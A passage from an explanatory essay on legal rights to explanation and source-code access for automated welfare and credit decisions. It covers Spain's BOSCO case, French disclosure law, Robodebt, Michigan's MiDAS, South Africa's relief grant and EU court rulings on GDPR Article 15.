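Spain's Supreme Court agreed in November 2024 to hear the case, according to Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), and overturned the earlier judgments on September 11, 2025. Spanish law lets an authority withhold information to protect property or public security, but only if the refusal is justified and proportionate. The judges found that the appeal court had listed the dangers of disclosure without weighing them against the public's interest in access.

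They accepted that the state owned the copyright. But copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their costs, and a ministry that writes a program to carry out a public duty is not competing in a market. This reasoning applies less easily to a private supplier such as the maker of COMPAS.

The judges observed that the security risk described by the Cryptologic Centre exists for all software, so if it were enough on its own to justify secrecy, nobody could obtain any program's code. They thought openness could also make a program safer, because its programmers would take more care and outsiders would find flaws early. Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, during the pandemic.

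Several features of BOSCO strengthened the case for access. It determines who gets a social benefit that applicants badly need, refuses people without giving reasons, and repeats any error in every similar case. At the time, Spain also had no independent authority to supervise such programs. The judges concluded that the ministry's explanation of how BOSCO worked was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check precisely whether the program followed the regulation.

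The judges seem to have dealt with security too quickly in one respect. They described the risk as confined to a narrow operation, the electricity discount, although the main fear was that an attacker would use BOSCO to reach other databases. At the hearing, Civio had offered to compromise by asking for at least the part of the code that makes the decision, which need not reveal how the program logs in to the tax agency. If the programmers had kept the two parts separate, releasing only the decision code would probably have given Civio most of what it needed at less risk. The government replied that its objections covered the whole application, and the judges ordered it to provide the whole code.

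The order gives Civio access to the source code but does not require publication. The judges mentioned conditions that could reduce the danger of misuse, such as a duty of confidentiality or a ban on passing the code on, but included none in the order. Such conditions would protect the databases better, though they might prevent Civio from showing the public the lines that contain a mistake. The judges held only that access to source code may sometimes be necessary, so other authorities can still argue that their programs are different.

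Civio reported that it still did not have the code at the end of 2025, more than three months after winning its case. The documents it has put online include the functional analysis, the test cases and the ruling, but not the code.

### What an expert can find in the code

A simplified example with invented rules shows why a description may not be enough. Suppose a household qualifies if its income is below a limit *or* it is a large family, but a programmer types "and" instead of "or".

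| Household | Under the regulation | Under the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, large family | Discount | Discount |
| Low income, not a large family | Discount | Refusal |
| Higher income, large family | Discount | Refusal |
| Higher income, not a large family | Refusal | Refusal |

The ministry could truthfully write that the program checks income and family size. The program's tests would also pass if they covered only the households in the top and bottom rows. Someone reading the code could find the mistake in one line.

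Someone who could run the program on all four households would also find the error. A ministry could offer a public test version with no connection to real records, which would let welfare advisers look for errors without reading code and would give attackers less to study than the source code would. But ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 possible households, and testers may miss the combination that fails, whereas the code contains the rules for all of them. Ideally, an expert would have both the code and a version to run, as the reviewers of New York's DNA software did.

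This kind of check works well for BOSCO because the regulation determines the correct answer for every household. It also creates no serious risk of gaming, since the requirements are already public law. By contrast, no regulation sets how many points a risk score should assign to a single parent or a change of address. An expert can learn from the code how the score is calculated, but needs data on outcomes to judge whether those points are justified.

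A neural network's code alone reveals even less. It may be only a few hundred lines that tell the computer how to multiply and add, while everything the network has learned is in its weights, which even experts cannot read.

Even for BOSCO, the code is a poor explanation for an applicant who has been refused. She needs to know, for instance, that the tax records put her household 300 euros above the income limit, so she can check whether they include the income of a son who has moved out. The program must already have made that comparison, so adding it to her letter should take little work. The Tribunal Supremo criticised the absence of reasons, but because Civio's case was about access to information, the court granted Civio access to the code without requiring that applicants be given reasons.

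Better code also cannot help people who never apply. CostedeOportunidad's *El bono social eléctrico*, a September 2026 analysis by two economists, found that more than half of the households entitled to the discount do not receive it. BOSCO's errors may account for some of these households, but the figure also includes households it has never checked.

### France's duty to explain a decision

French law starts with the affected person. Under the Digital Republic Act of 2016, an authority that uses an algorithm to take a decision about an individual must, if she asks, give her the rules and main characteristics of the processing. A 2017 decree lists four things she should receive, which Edwards and Veale set out. If Marta's agency were French, its reply might look like this:

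| What the decree requires | What the agency would tell Marta |
|---|---|
| How much, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision | A total of 7 points stopped your payment. No official looked at your file first. |
| The data and where they came from | Addresses from your claim, earnings from your employer, late forms from our post log |
| The parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, applied to her situation | One change of address: 2. Uneven earnings: 3. Adult child at home: 0. Two late forms: 2. |
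| The operations carried out | We added the points and compared the total with 7. |

This is close to the table of points that would let Marta notice the form she handed in early. It would be more useful to her than the source code and requires no technical skill.

Edwards and Veale think the French duty improves on the EU's general data protection rules because it also covers programs that only assist an official, and because its reference to the person's own situation implies an explanation of the decision about her rather than an overview of the system. They expect weights to be of little use when the inputs correspond to nothing a person would recognise, as in many neural networks. Adding explanations to an old system may also be impractical.

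The duty applies only if Marta makes a request, and the law has exceptions, including for national security and for preventing offences. The second exception matters for benefit fraud. An agency that only selects people for inspection may also argue that the duty does not apply because it has not yet taken a decision about them.

### The 2018 limit on self-revising algorithms

In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, approved a change in the law that let authorities make more individual decisions by algorithm alone, but it set limits. An authority must understand and control its algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the affected person, clearly and in detail, how it applied the algorithm to her. The Council therefore ruled out basing a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's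 control and approval.

It also held that an authority must not base an individual decision on an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without harming a protected secret or interest. A French agency therefore could not automatically stop Marta's payment using a formula it kept secret on those grounds.

The ban on self-revision does not rule out all machine learning, because a neural network that an agency trains once and then freezes does not revise its own rules. The agency would still have to explain each result in detail, and the Council did not specify whether an approximate after-the-fact explanation would be enough. If such an explanation is not enough, the ruling would effectively require interpretable models for fully automated decisions.

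An authority can avoid these limits by having an official make the final decision. This protects the claimant if the official examines the file and can disagree with the program. But Edwards and Veale note that human involvement in such systems is often nominal, and an official who approves every result would do little to replace the protection the claimant has lost.

### The code of the French family benefits score

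The disputed score that France's family benefit offices use to select files for inspection is a test case for the French approach. The score is a logistic regression with fixed weights, so it does not revise itself, and inspectors decide whether money has to be repaid.

La Quadrature du Net used France's law on access to administrative documents to obtain the source code of two versions of the algorithm that the benefits agency had used between 2010 and 2018. It published the code in November 2023. The agency kept the version then in use secret, arguing that releasing it would help people cheat.

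The old code did let outsiders see which circumstances raised a score, including having a low income, being unemployed, receiving the minimum income benefit, living in a poor neighbourhood and spending a large share of income on rent. Working while receiving the disability allowance was among the factors that raised it most. Campaigners concluded that the agency was directing its inspections at the poorest people.

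The agency replied that it uses the score to find payment errors, not poor people. Benefits that depend on income require frequent declarations, and people whose income or household keeps changing make more mistakes in them, usually unintentional ones. An inspection can also reveal that the agency has underpaid a family.

The code cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides could be right. Suppose the agency has overpaid 20 percent of disabled workers and 10 percent of other claimants (invented figures). The factor then predicts overpayments well, but if the agency inspected all the disabled workers, four in five would go through an inspection that found no overpayment. Whether that is acceptable depends on how intrusive inspections are, how much money they recover, and whether the agency could prevent the errors by simplifying its forms. Without the code, though, few people outside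 the agency would have known about the issue.

In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They argued that it breached data protection law and discriminated against vulnerable people. A judgment on that score might not settle whether the newer score, which the agency published in January 2026, is lawful. The agency weakened its claim that secrecy was essential by publishing the newer score, although claimants may find the new factors harder to manipulate.

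All these disclosures depended on organisations with lawyers, programmers and the time to pursue them for years. Edwards and Veale found a similar pattern in requests for personal data, which mainly journalists and insiders use effectively. This is a good reason not to treat published code as a sufficient remedy for an individual claimant. The code can still help her, because a correction that Civio wins would apply to every household with the same problem.

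### Whether registers can replace the code

A public register costs less than a lawsuit and creates almost no security risk. It also helps people find out that a program exists, which they must know before they can ask for its code. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a count of 34 registers in the EU alone. The United Kingdom made its reporting standard mandatory for all central government departments in 2024.

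The evidence that registers inform the public is weak. Early research on the registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki found that they covered mostly uncontroversial municipal services and left out sensitive uses such as welfare fraud detection. Peljto and colleagues audited two German platforms against a checklist drawn from a proposal for a national register. They found gaps in several areas, particularly the documentation of training data and the assessment of risks. On one of the platforms, only two-thirds of the listed systems were in operation in May 2026.

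These German platforms are a harsh test of registers in general, because neither is a comprehensive public register and reporting is not compulsory. But a stricter register could have a similar weakness, because the authority that uses a program usually writes the entry and nobody independent has to check it. If a ministry had believed that BOSCO followed the regulation, it would have said so in good faith, and its entry would have been wrong about widows.

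Which systems a register includes can also depend on how it defines AI. The EU is setting up a database of high-risk AI systems, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines list logistic regression among the methods that do not count as AI. A national register that adopted the same definition could omit the French family benefits score. Peljto and colleagues report a similar concern about fixed rules that decide who is eligible for a benefit, as BOSCO's do.

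## Robodebt, South Africa's relief grant and the cost of giving reasons

The cost objection to a right to explanation is that explaining individual decisions takes staff time and money that a welfare agency needs for other work. A ministry can correct a mistake in its source code once for everybody, but an agency has to send an individual explanation to each person and then deal with those who reply. A state that issues millions of decisions might have to pay fewer people, pay them less or keep them waiting longer so that it can give reasons and a review to those it refuses. American courts already weigh this burden when they decide how much procedure due process requires.

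The strength of the objection depends on what the agency has to do. Printing reasons that a program has already produced costs almost nothing, but having an official read every file is expensive. Reasons can also change the number of appeals, because some people will notice mistakes and appeal, while others will learn that a refusal was correct and decide not to.

Few measurements of these costs exist. Australia and South Africa have both defended automated welfare decisions on a very large scale, but neither government seems to have published an estimate of the cost of a reasoned decision. Most available figures are for the cost of running an automated scheme, compensating its victims or paying benefits to more people.

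### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services used from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid social security. It used fixed arithmetic, not machine learning. People on benefits had reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a total for a longer period. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the scheme spread the tax office's total evenly over that period and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the person did not explain the difference, the department issued them a debt.

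Leah, an invented casual worker, earned $26,000 in a year. From July to December she had a few shifts, claimed a benefit and correctly reported her earnings. From January to June she worked full time and claimed nothing. Under a simplified rule, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (All amounts in this example and in the Australian cases are in Australian dollars.)

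| July to December, per fortnight | What happened | What the program assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $200 | $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 − $50 = $450 | $500 − $450 = $50 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $400 |

The false overpayment comes to $5,200 over 13 fortnights. The calculation would be right only if Leah had earned the same amount every fortnight. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford told the ANU Reporter that Australia had changed its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work. Averaging was therefore least accurate for people who had taken the kind of work those changes encouraged.

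### What the letters left out

The department asked people to confirm or correct their income online and used averages for many who didn't respond. Its early letters did not explain that it would calculate these averages by dividing the tax office's figure evenly. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also criticised the first letters for leaving out the number of a dedicated helpline and not saying that people could ask for more time.

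A useful letter to Leah could have been two sentences long: "You reported $200 for each fortnight from July to December. We have assumed that you earned $1,000." She would have seen the mistake immediately. The program needed both numbers to calculate the debt, so including them would have cost almost nothing.

Leah might still have struggled to prove it. The scheme covered benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Her old employer might have closed since then. Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, notes that the scheme reduced human investigation of discrepancies. Much of that work passed to the people who received the letters. If 433,000 people each spent five hours (an invented figure) looking for payslips and calling the department, they would have spent over two million hours, which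 would not appear in the department's accounts.

Vredenburgh uses this scheme to argue that people can challenge a bad method once it becomes public. Many did, and the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. But the government kept raising debts solely from averages until November 2019, the month it conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato. By then the tribunal that heard benefit appeals had repeatedly rejected averaging, and the government had received legal advice that the method was unlawful. The tribunal's first-level decisions were private, so a person who won could do little to warn others.

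The obstacle in those years was the government's unwillingness to act on what it knew. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the prime minister quoted its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, who called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, describes a rushed scheme whose designers gave little thought to welfare recipients, and "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal its lack of a legal basis. Even the Ombudsman, an official watchdog, could not rely on the explanation it received. Australia's anti-corruption commission later found that a former deputy secretary of a department had acted corruptly by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017, according to the Canberra Daily, but it did not refer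 the finding to prosecutors.

### What the scheme cost

The government promoted Robodebt as a way to save money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme examined what it called the "unreality" of the projected savings. A minister read out its totals at a press conference, transcribed in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the compensation paid to the people affected.

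| Item | Amount | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people | at least $1,763 million | Federal Court of Australia |
| Money collected from about 381,000 of them | $751 million | Federal Court of Australia |
| Running, suspending and winding back the scheme | $971 million | Royal Commission |
| The same, minus estimated savings | $565 million | Royal Commission |
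| First settlement, paid in 2022 | about $112 million | Services Australia |
| Second settlement, approved in June 2026 | $475 million | Services Australia |
| Legal and administrative costs of the second settlement | up to $73.5 million | Services Australia |

In May 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected on averaged debts and cancel the rest. The second settlement followed because the Royal Commission uncovered evidence for a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share in it and puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That total is close to the sum of all the debts, both settlements and the costs of the second one, so it probably includes about $1 billion that the government had demanded but never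 collected. Cancelling a false debt is not a real loss to the state, so the Royal Commission's net figure is a better measure of the waste, although it predates the second settlement.

The settlement gives a rough idea of what individual checks cost, though none of these amounts is the price of an explanation. Administering 125,000 claims for $60 million comes to $480 a person. At that rate, checking all 433,000 debts before sending a demand would have cost about $208 million, well under half of the scheme's net cost. The checks could have cost even less, because assessing compensation may take more work than comparing payslips with reported earnings.

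Financial figures also don't measure the worst effects. The Federal Court judge who approved the settlement wrote that there were many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt.

### Automated fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits, and added accusations of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, a program called MiDAS applied fixed rules to records from claimants and employers, often with no official checking the result. A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS could spread someone's earnings evenly over a quarter, which made it look as if they had worked in weeks when they were unemployed. It then sent a questionnaire that did not explain why they were under suspicion, often to an online account they no longer used, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as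 grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed sum. When the state later reviewed about 22,000 fully automated findings, it found no fraud in 93 percent of them, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. A clear letter by post would have let many people correct the earnings. But fraud requires intent, which comparing earnings records cannot establish, so even if the arithmetic had been accurate, a person would have needed to judge the case before any accusation was made.

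### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

In South Africa the dispute is about automated refusals rather than debts. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for adults under 60 who had no other support. It now pays R370 (about 23 US dollars) a month. The automated checks amount to fixed rules, as the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) describes them.

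Since April 2022 people have had to apply online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) compares each application with government databases, including those on tax, student aid and unemployment insurance, and asks the bank how much money went into the applicant's account that month. SASSA refuses anyone who received more than R624. If the bank's figure conflicts with the databases, SASSA relies on the bank's figure.

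The bank check counts deposits regardless of their purpose. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley gives the examples of a temporary loan and money received for someone else. Suppose an unemployed woman borrows R400 for medicine and receives R300 for a sister who has no bank account. Her deposits total R700, so she loses the grant for that month even though she has no income.

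The databases contain a different kind of error, since they can list people long after they leave a course or stop receiving unemployment insurance. A 2021 report by a university research unit and a team from the National Treasury estimated that old data could lead SASSA to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35 percent. The estimate was based on the age of the records and how often people change jobs, not on a count of wrongful refusals, and it predates the 2022 rules. But both sides in the lawsuit accepted that the databases were unreliable.

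People could appeal, but only online and without submitting new evidence, so the woman with the loan could not have used a note from her neighbour. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at a later hearing the campaigners' lawyer put the number of appeals at one million a month, with 99 percent refused, and called this a "massive red flag". The percentage alone does not show whether the original refusals were correct. It would be high if nearly all of them were, but it could also be high if many were wrong, because an appeal that relies on the same records as the original decision will confirm most of its mistakes.

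Between March and April 2022, when the new rules took effect, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was 69 percent in both months, so approvals fell because fewer people applied, and a better refusal letter could not have reached people who did not apply. It is unclear how many people the online form deterred, because the government had also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. After another lawsuit the limit rose to R624, and approvals had recovered to 8.3 million by March 2023.

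### The High Court ruling

Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala agreed with most of their case. He accepted that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, but found that these safeguards excluded eligible people in order to save money. He held that:

- applicants must be able to apply at SASSA's offices as well as online;
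- "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" means regular money that a person has a legal right to receive;
- the bank and database checks were invalid;
- people who appeal may submit new evidence;
- the government must plan to raise the grant and the income limit.

The judge left in place two questions on the form about how applicants support themselves, because the answers could help SASSA identify real income. None of his twenty orders requires SASSA to explain a refusal. He was mainly concerned with what the system counted and whom it excluded.

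The government appealed. In June, the Institute for Economic Justice (2026), in *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August*, accused the Treasury of pushing SASSA to extend the same checks to grants for children, disabled people and older people while the appeal was pending. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026, but had not given judgment by November 25. On that date Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reported that about eight million people were receiving the grant and that the government had extended it to March 2028.

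The Global Center on AI Governance, which intervened in the appeal, asked for more than Twala had ordered. Its lawyer argued that an automated decision about survival support requires "individualised, intelligible reasons". The state replied that SASSA already tells people why it refused them, and that they can then correct the relevant database. Twala had called it absurd to make applicants maintain the government's own records. A reason is also of little use to someone who can't submit evidence against it, and the state had conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow.

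### The South African government's case

The state's strongest practical argument concerns scale. The system checks about 15 million people every month. The state's lawyer said that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. If officials spent ten minutes a month on each person, the work would take 2.5 million hours a month, or about 15,600 full-time staff. At an illustrative R20,000 a month per employee, this would cost R3.75 billion a year, enough to pay the grant to about 845,000 people. Many applicants would understandably prefer a fast automated payment to a careful official's decision three months later.

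But the campaigners did not ask for that. Their lawyer described in-person applications as an extra option for the minority who cannot apply online, and SASSA could keep automated approvals. If officials spent half an hour on each of the million monthly appeals, the work would require 3,125 staff and R750 million a year under the same assumptions, enough to fund about 169,000 grants. That is still a serious cost, but better data and clearer reasons should reduce the number of appeals.

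The Treasury's larger estimates are mostly for higher grants and more recipients. It told the appeal judges that the changes could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp, or R93 billion to R109 billion, according to Roberts. In the High Court, the state had also warned that excluding loans and gifts from income could cost up to R60 billion a year, a figure the judge considered speculative. Money paid to people who were always eligible is not a cost of explaining decisions to them. If the state cannot afford to pay them, it can lower the income limit openly, as the campaigners' lawyer suggested, and voters and courts can judge that choice.

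The Treasury also argues that judges should not direct public spending, that taxes cannot support a much larger grant, and that economic growth and jobs will do more to reduce poverty. These are reasonable objections to the order to raise the grant, but they don't justify refusing someone because she once appeared on a student aid list. A cheap check isn't necessarily a bad one, and the state can fairly say that bank records catch undeclared wages that a questionnaire would miss. SASSA could keep checking bank records but ask applicants about a deposit before refusing them.

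### Which errors an explanation could have prevented

The mistakes in these schemes needed different remedies:

| Mistake | What a clear explanation would do | What else the person would need |
|---|---|---|
| Leah's earnings spread over the year | Let her spot the false figure | An agency that bears the burden of proving the debt |
| An applicant still listed as a student | Tell her which record is out of date | An appeal that accepts new evidence |
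| A loan counted as income | Tell her why she lost the grant | A different definition of income |
| A Michigan claimant accused of fraud | Let her correct the dates, if it reached her | A person to decide whether she meant to deceive |
| Someone without a phone or internet access | Nothing, because she never applied | An office where she can apply |
| An approved applicant whom SASSA does not pay | Little | A working payment system |

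Both sides in the South African case accepted that 10 to 15 percent of approved applicants went unpaid each month.

In the first two rows, the agency's software already has the fact that the person needs, so cost is almost no reason to withhold it. Cost is a stronger objection where officials must read evidence or judge intent, but an agency can limit that work to disputed cases and to decisions that take money away. In Robodebt, the most important safeguard was the legal requirement to prove a debt. If the government had obeyed it, people who never opened a letter would have been protected too.

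### Australia's I-CAN dispute

Australians are now arguing about software that will set the funding of about 800,000 disabled people in the National Disability Insurance Scheme. The government plans to base the amounts on the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN), which it calls the gold standard. *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports criticism from an anonymous tip and an independent researcher's submission to the Senate. These critics say that nobody has properly validated the tool or independently reviewed it. It may also meet the legal definition of a medical device, although nobody has asked the regulator to approve it.

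An anonymous tip and one submission are limited evidence, and the government could answer much of the criticism by publishing its validation studies. Individual explanations would not resolve the criticism because, as in Idaho, a participant could see every rating in her assessment and find no mistake, even if the formula that turned the ratings into money was wrong for people with her condition.

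Testing the tool before launch would cost much less than correcting it afterwards. The government could have two assessors independently rate the same 500 participants to see how often the assessors disagree. If each assessment cost $1,000, an invented figure, the test would cost $1 million, or $1.25 for each person in the scheme. To learn whether the budgets are large enough, the government would also have to compare them with the actual cost of the participants' care.

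## The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union a right to learn something about how automated decisions affecting them work. It has applied since May 2018 to companies and most public authorities, whether they use a fixed formula or machine learning. Lawyers argued until 2025 about whether the right entitles anyone to an explanation of a particular decision. The leading cases concern private credit scores, so applying them to welfare requires some inference. The police and criminal courts work under a weaker law.

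### What the GDPR promises

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires them, if a law authorises them and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the decision rests on a contract or consent, she can give her point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene, but the article doesn't mention an explanation.

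Articles 13, 14 and 15 require an organisation that makes such decisions to say so and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the likely consequences. It must do this around the time it obtains the data, under Articles 13 and 14, and when the person asks, under Article 15.

An explicit right to "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no rights by itself.

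### The argument over "meaningful information"

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* that the GDPR gave people only a limited "right to be informed". They thought it required organisations to disclose a modest amount about how a system works, which they can do at any time, but not to explain individual decisions, which they can do only after making them.

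"Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the ..." (2017) examines every provision that might support a right to have a specific decision explained. Article 22 does not include an explanation among its safeguards, and recital 71, which mentions one, is not binding. Articles 13 and 14 apply before there is a decision to explain. Article 15 also applies afterwards, but it uses the same wording as Articles 13 and 14, so the paper interprets it as covering only the system's general workings. An earlier draft of the regulation contained a right to have specific decisions explained, and its omission from the final text appears intentional.

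Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in 2017 that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, at a minimum to exercise her right to contest the decision. They also doubted that one could explain a system without explaining its decisions. Marta's score supports them, because anyone with the four rules and her file can work out exactly why her payment stopped. Wachter and colleagues had accepted that this was possible for simple models that an organisation fully discloses, so the disagreement mattered most for complex ones.

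### When a score counts as a decision

Germany's main credit bureau, SCHUFA, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. After SCHUFA sent a bank negative information about a woman called OQ in the court papers, the bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

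The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). As a comment on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the difficult question was whether a score that SCHUFA passes to someone else is itself a decision. Nobody seriously disputed that a computer produced the score or that a refused loan was significant.

The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low. On the view of SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, nobody would have had to explain it, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the bank did not know how the score worked.

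The ruling matters for welfare because agencies often describe their scores as mere advice. A score would probably count as the decision if officials approved nearly every stop it recommended, even if an official signed the letter, but probably not if they examined each file and rejected half the recommendations. Marta's case is easy to classify because her payment stops before anyone reviews her file, but selection for an inspection is harder. The Dutch judges in the SyRI case held that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life, but left open whether it was an automated decision under the GDPR.

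Most automated welfare decisions would rest on a law rather than a contract or consent, and Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law. The CJEU also interpreted this provision in favour of the people affected, holding that the law must at least let them obtain human intervention, state their views and challenge the decision.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman called CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more, and Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce the judgment.

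A second Austrian court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the personal data that had gone into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert also thought Dun & Bradstreet should list scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check that this information was true.

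The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled the old dispute by finding that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The judges reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that the information is mainly meant to let a person contest the decision, which she can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. It didn't matter that Recital 71 isn't binding, because the court used it to support its reading of an article that is.

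The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form the person can understand, and identify which of her data the program used. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, but complexity does not excuse giving no explanation. The judges suggested that telling CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result could be enough, which is a counterfactual explanation.

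The office could therefore send Marta a short letter listing the factors it used and telling her that steady earnings would have kept her payment going. The letter might comply with the ruling without drawing her attention to the late form. She could still find that error, because Article 15 separately entitles her to a copy of her data, including the office's record of when each form arrived. Experiments are needed to find out whether a counterfactual helps people who don't already suspect a mistake.

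The judgment is less clear about how anyone could verify an explanation. CK had strong grounds for distrust because the favourable score she received contradicted the refusal. The judges held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference and that she was entitled to see the profile it had sent the phone company. They didn't require it to give her other people's scores for comparison.

### Trade secrets go to a judge

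Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that member states may not set the outcome in advance. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

An official can read the company's formula and release only a plain summary, which protects the company. This arrangement is also better for the individual than the one Eric Loomis faced in Wisconsin, where the judges upheld his sentence without learning how COMPAS worked. Its weakness is that somebody must bring a complaint and wait. In CK's case, which was about a 10-euro phone contract, more than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the ruling in Luxembourg.

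In a case on the legal database gesetzefinden.at (2026), a man asked an organisation for his data in April 2021. The Austrian data protection authority found in January 2022 that the organisation had failed to explain the logic of its automated decision-making. The dispute was still before Austria's highest administrative court in 2026, and few people whose rent money has stopped could wait that long.

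### The German SCHUFA judgments of 2026

On October 21, 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases about SCHUFA's duty to explain its scores. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to a court in Dresden that had ruled for the consumers. But according to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, the written reasons still give consumers a substantial right to an explanation. If a score actually decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data, such as past defaults or recent credit applications, and how much weight it gave each type relative to the others. It can't refuse simply by calling its method a secret.

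The judges also dealt with a problem that the 2023 ruling had created. A rejected customer has to show that the score was decisive, but only the bank knows how it decided. Under the new rule, as the lawyer Hubrig (2026) explains in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a court presumes that the score caused the refusal if the refusal immediately follows SCHUFA's sending of the score. According to Rijo, six regional appeal courts had demanded too much proof.

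The same presumption would help a benefit claimant whose payment stopped the day after a program flagged her. However, the German judges were not considering a public agency, and she would first have to know about the flag.

Hubrig strongly criticises the other half of the judgments, because a person can demand the detailed explanation only after a score has harmed them. In the written reasons, the judges even question whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. In Hubrig's view, this reduces a right to control one's own data to a way of limiting damage afterwards.

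The restriction does little harm to someone who wants to contest a decision, since there is nothing to contest before a refusal. It does hurt someone who wants to plan ahead, and planning is part of what Vredenburgh means by informed self-advocacy. Marta could learn from the agency's general notice that it scores claimants, but she could not demand to see the weights until her rent money had stopped. An agency worried about gaming would see this delay as an advantage.

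### Police and criminal courts

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, rather than the GDPR, applies when police, prosecutors or criminal courts use data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Each member state has put the directive into its own law. The GDPR would normally still cover Marta's agency while it checked her entitlement, but the directive would cover the police if the agency reported her for fraud.

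Article 11 of the directive restricts fully automated decisions that harm people and guarantees at least human intervention. Article 14 lets people ask for their data, its origin and the purposes it is used for, but it omits "meaningful information about the logic involved", the phrase that was decisive in CK's case. Recital 38 mentions an explanation, but the CJEU's 2025 argument would be hard to repeat here because it relied on a recital together with a binding article, and the directive has no equivalent article.

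Countries may also restrict access to the data, partly or completely, to avoid obstructing an inquiry, prejudicing the detection of crime or endangering security. An authority that refuses access can withhold its reasons if giving them would defeat the purpose of the restriction. The person can then ask the data protection authority to check on her behalf, but that body may tell her only that it has carried out the checks.

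Such limits make sense during an investigation, because a suspect who learned that his phone records had triggered a flag could destroy evidence. The limits are much harder to justify for Owen, who already knows that the court is considering his detention and whose lawyer can't challenge a score without knowing its basis. He would have to rely on national criminal procedure and the right to a fair trial.

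### Passenger data and self-learning systems

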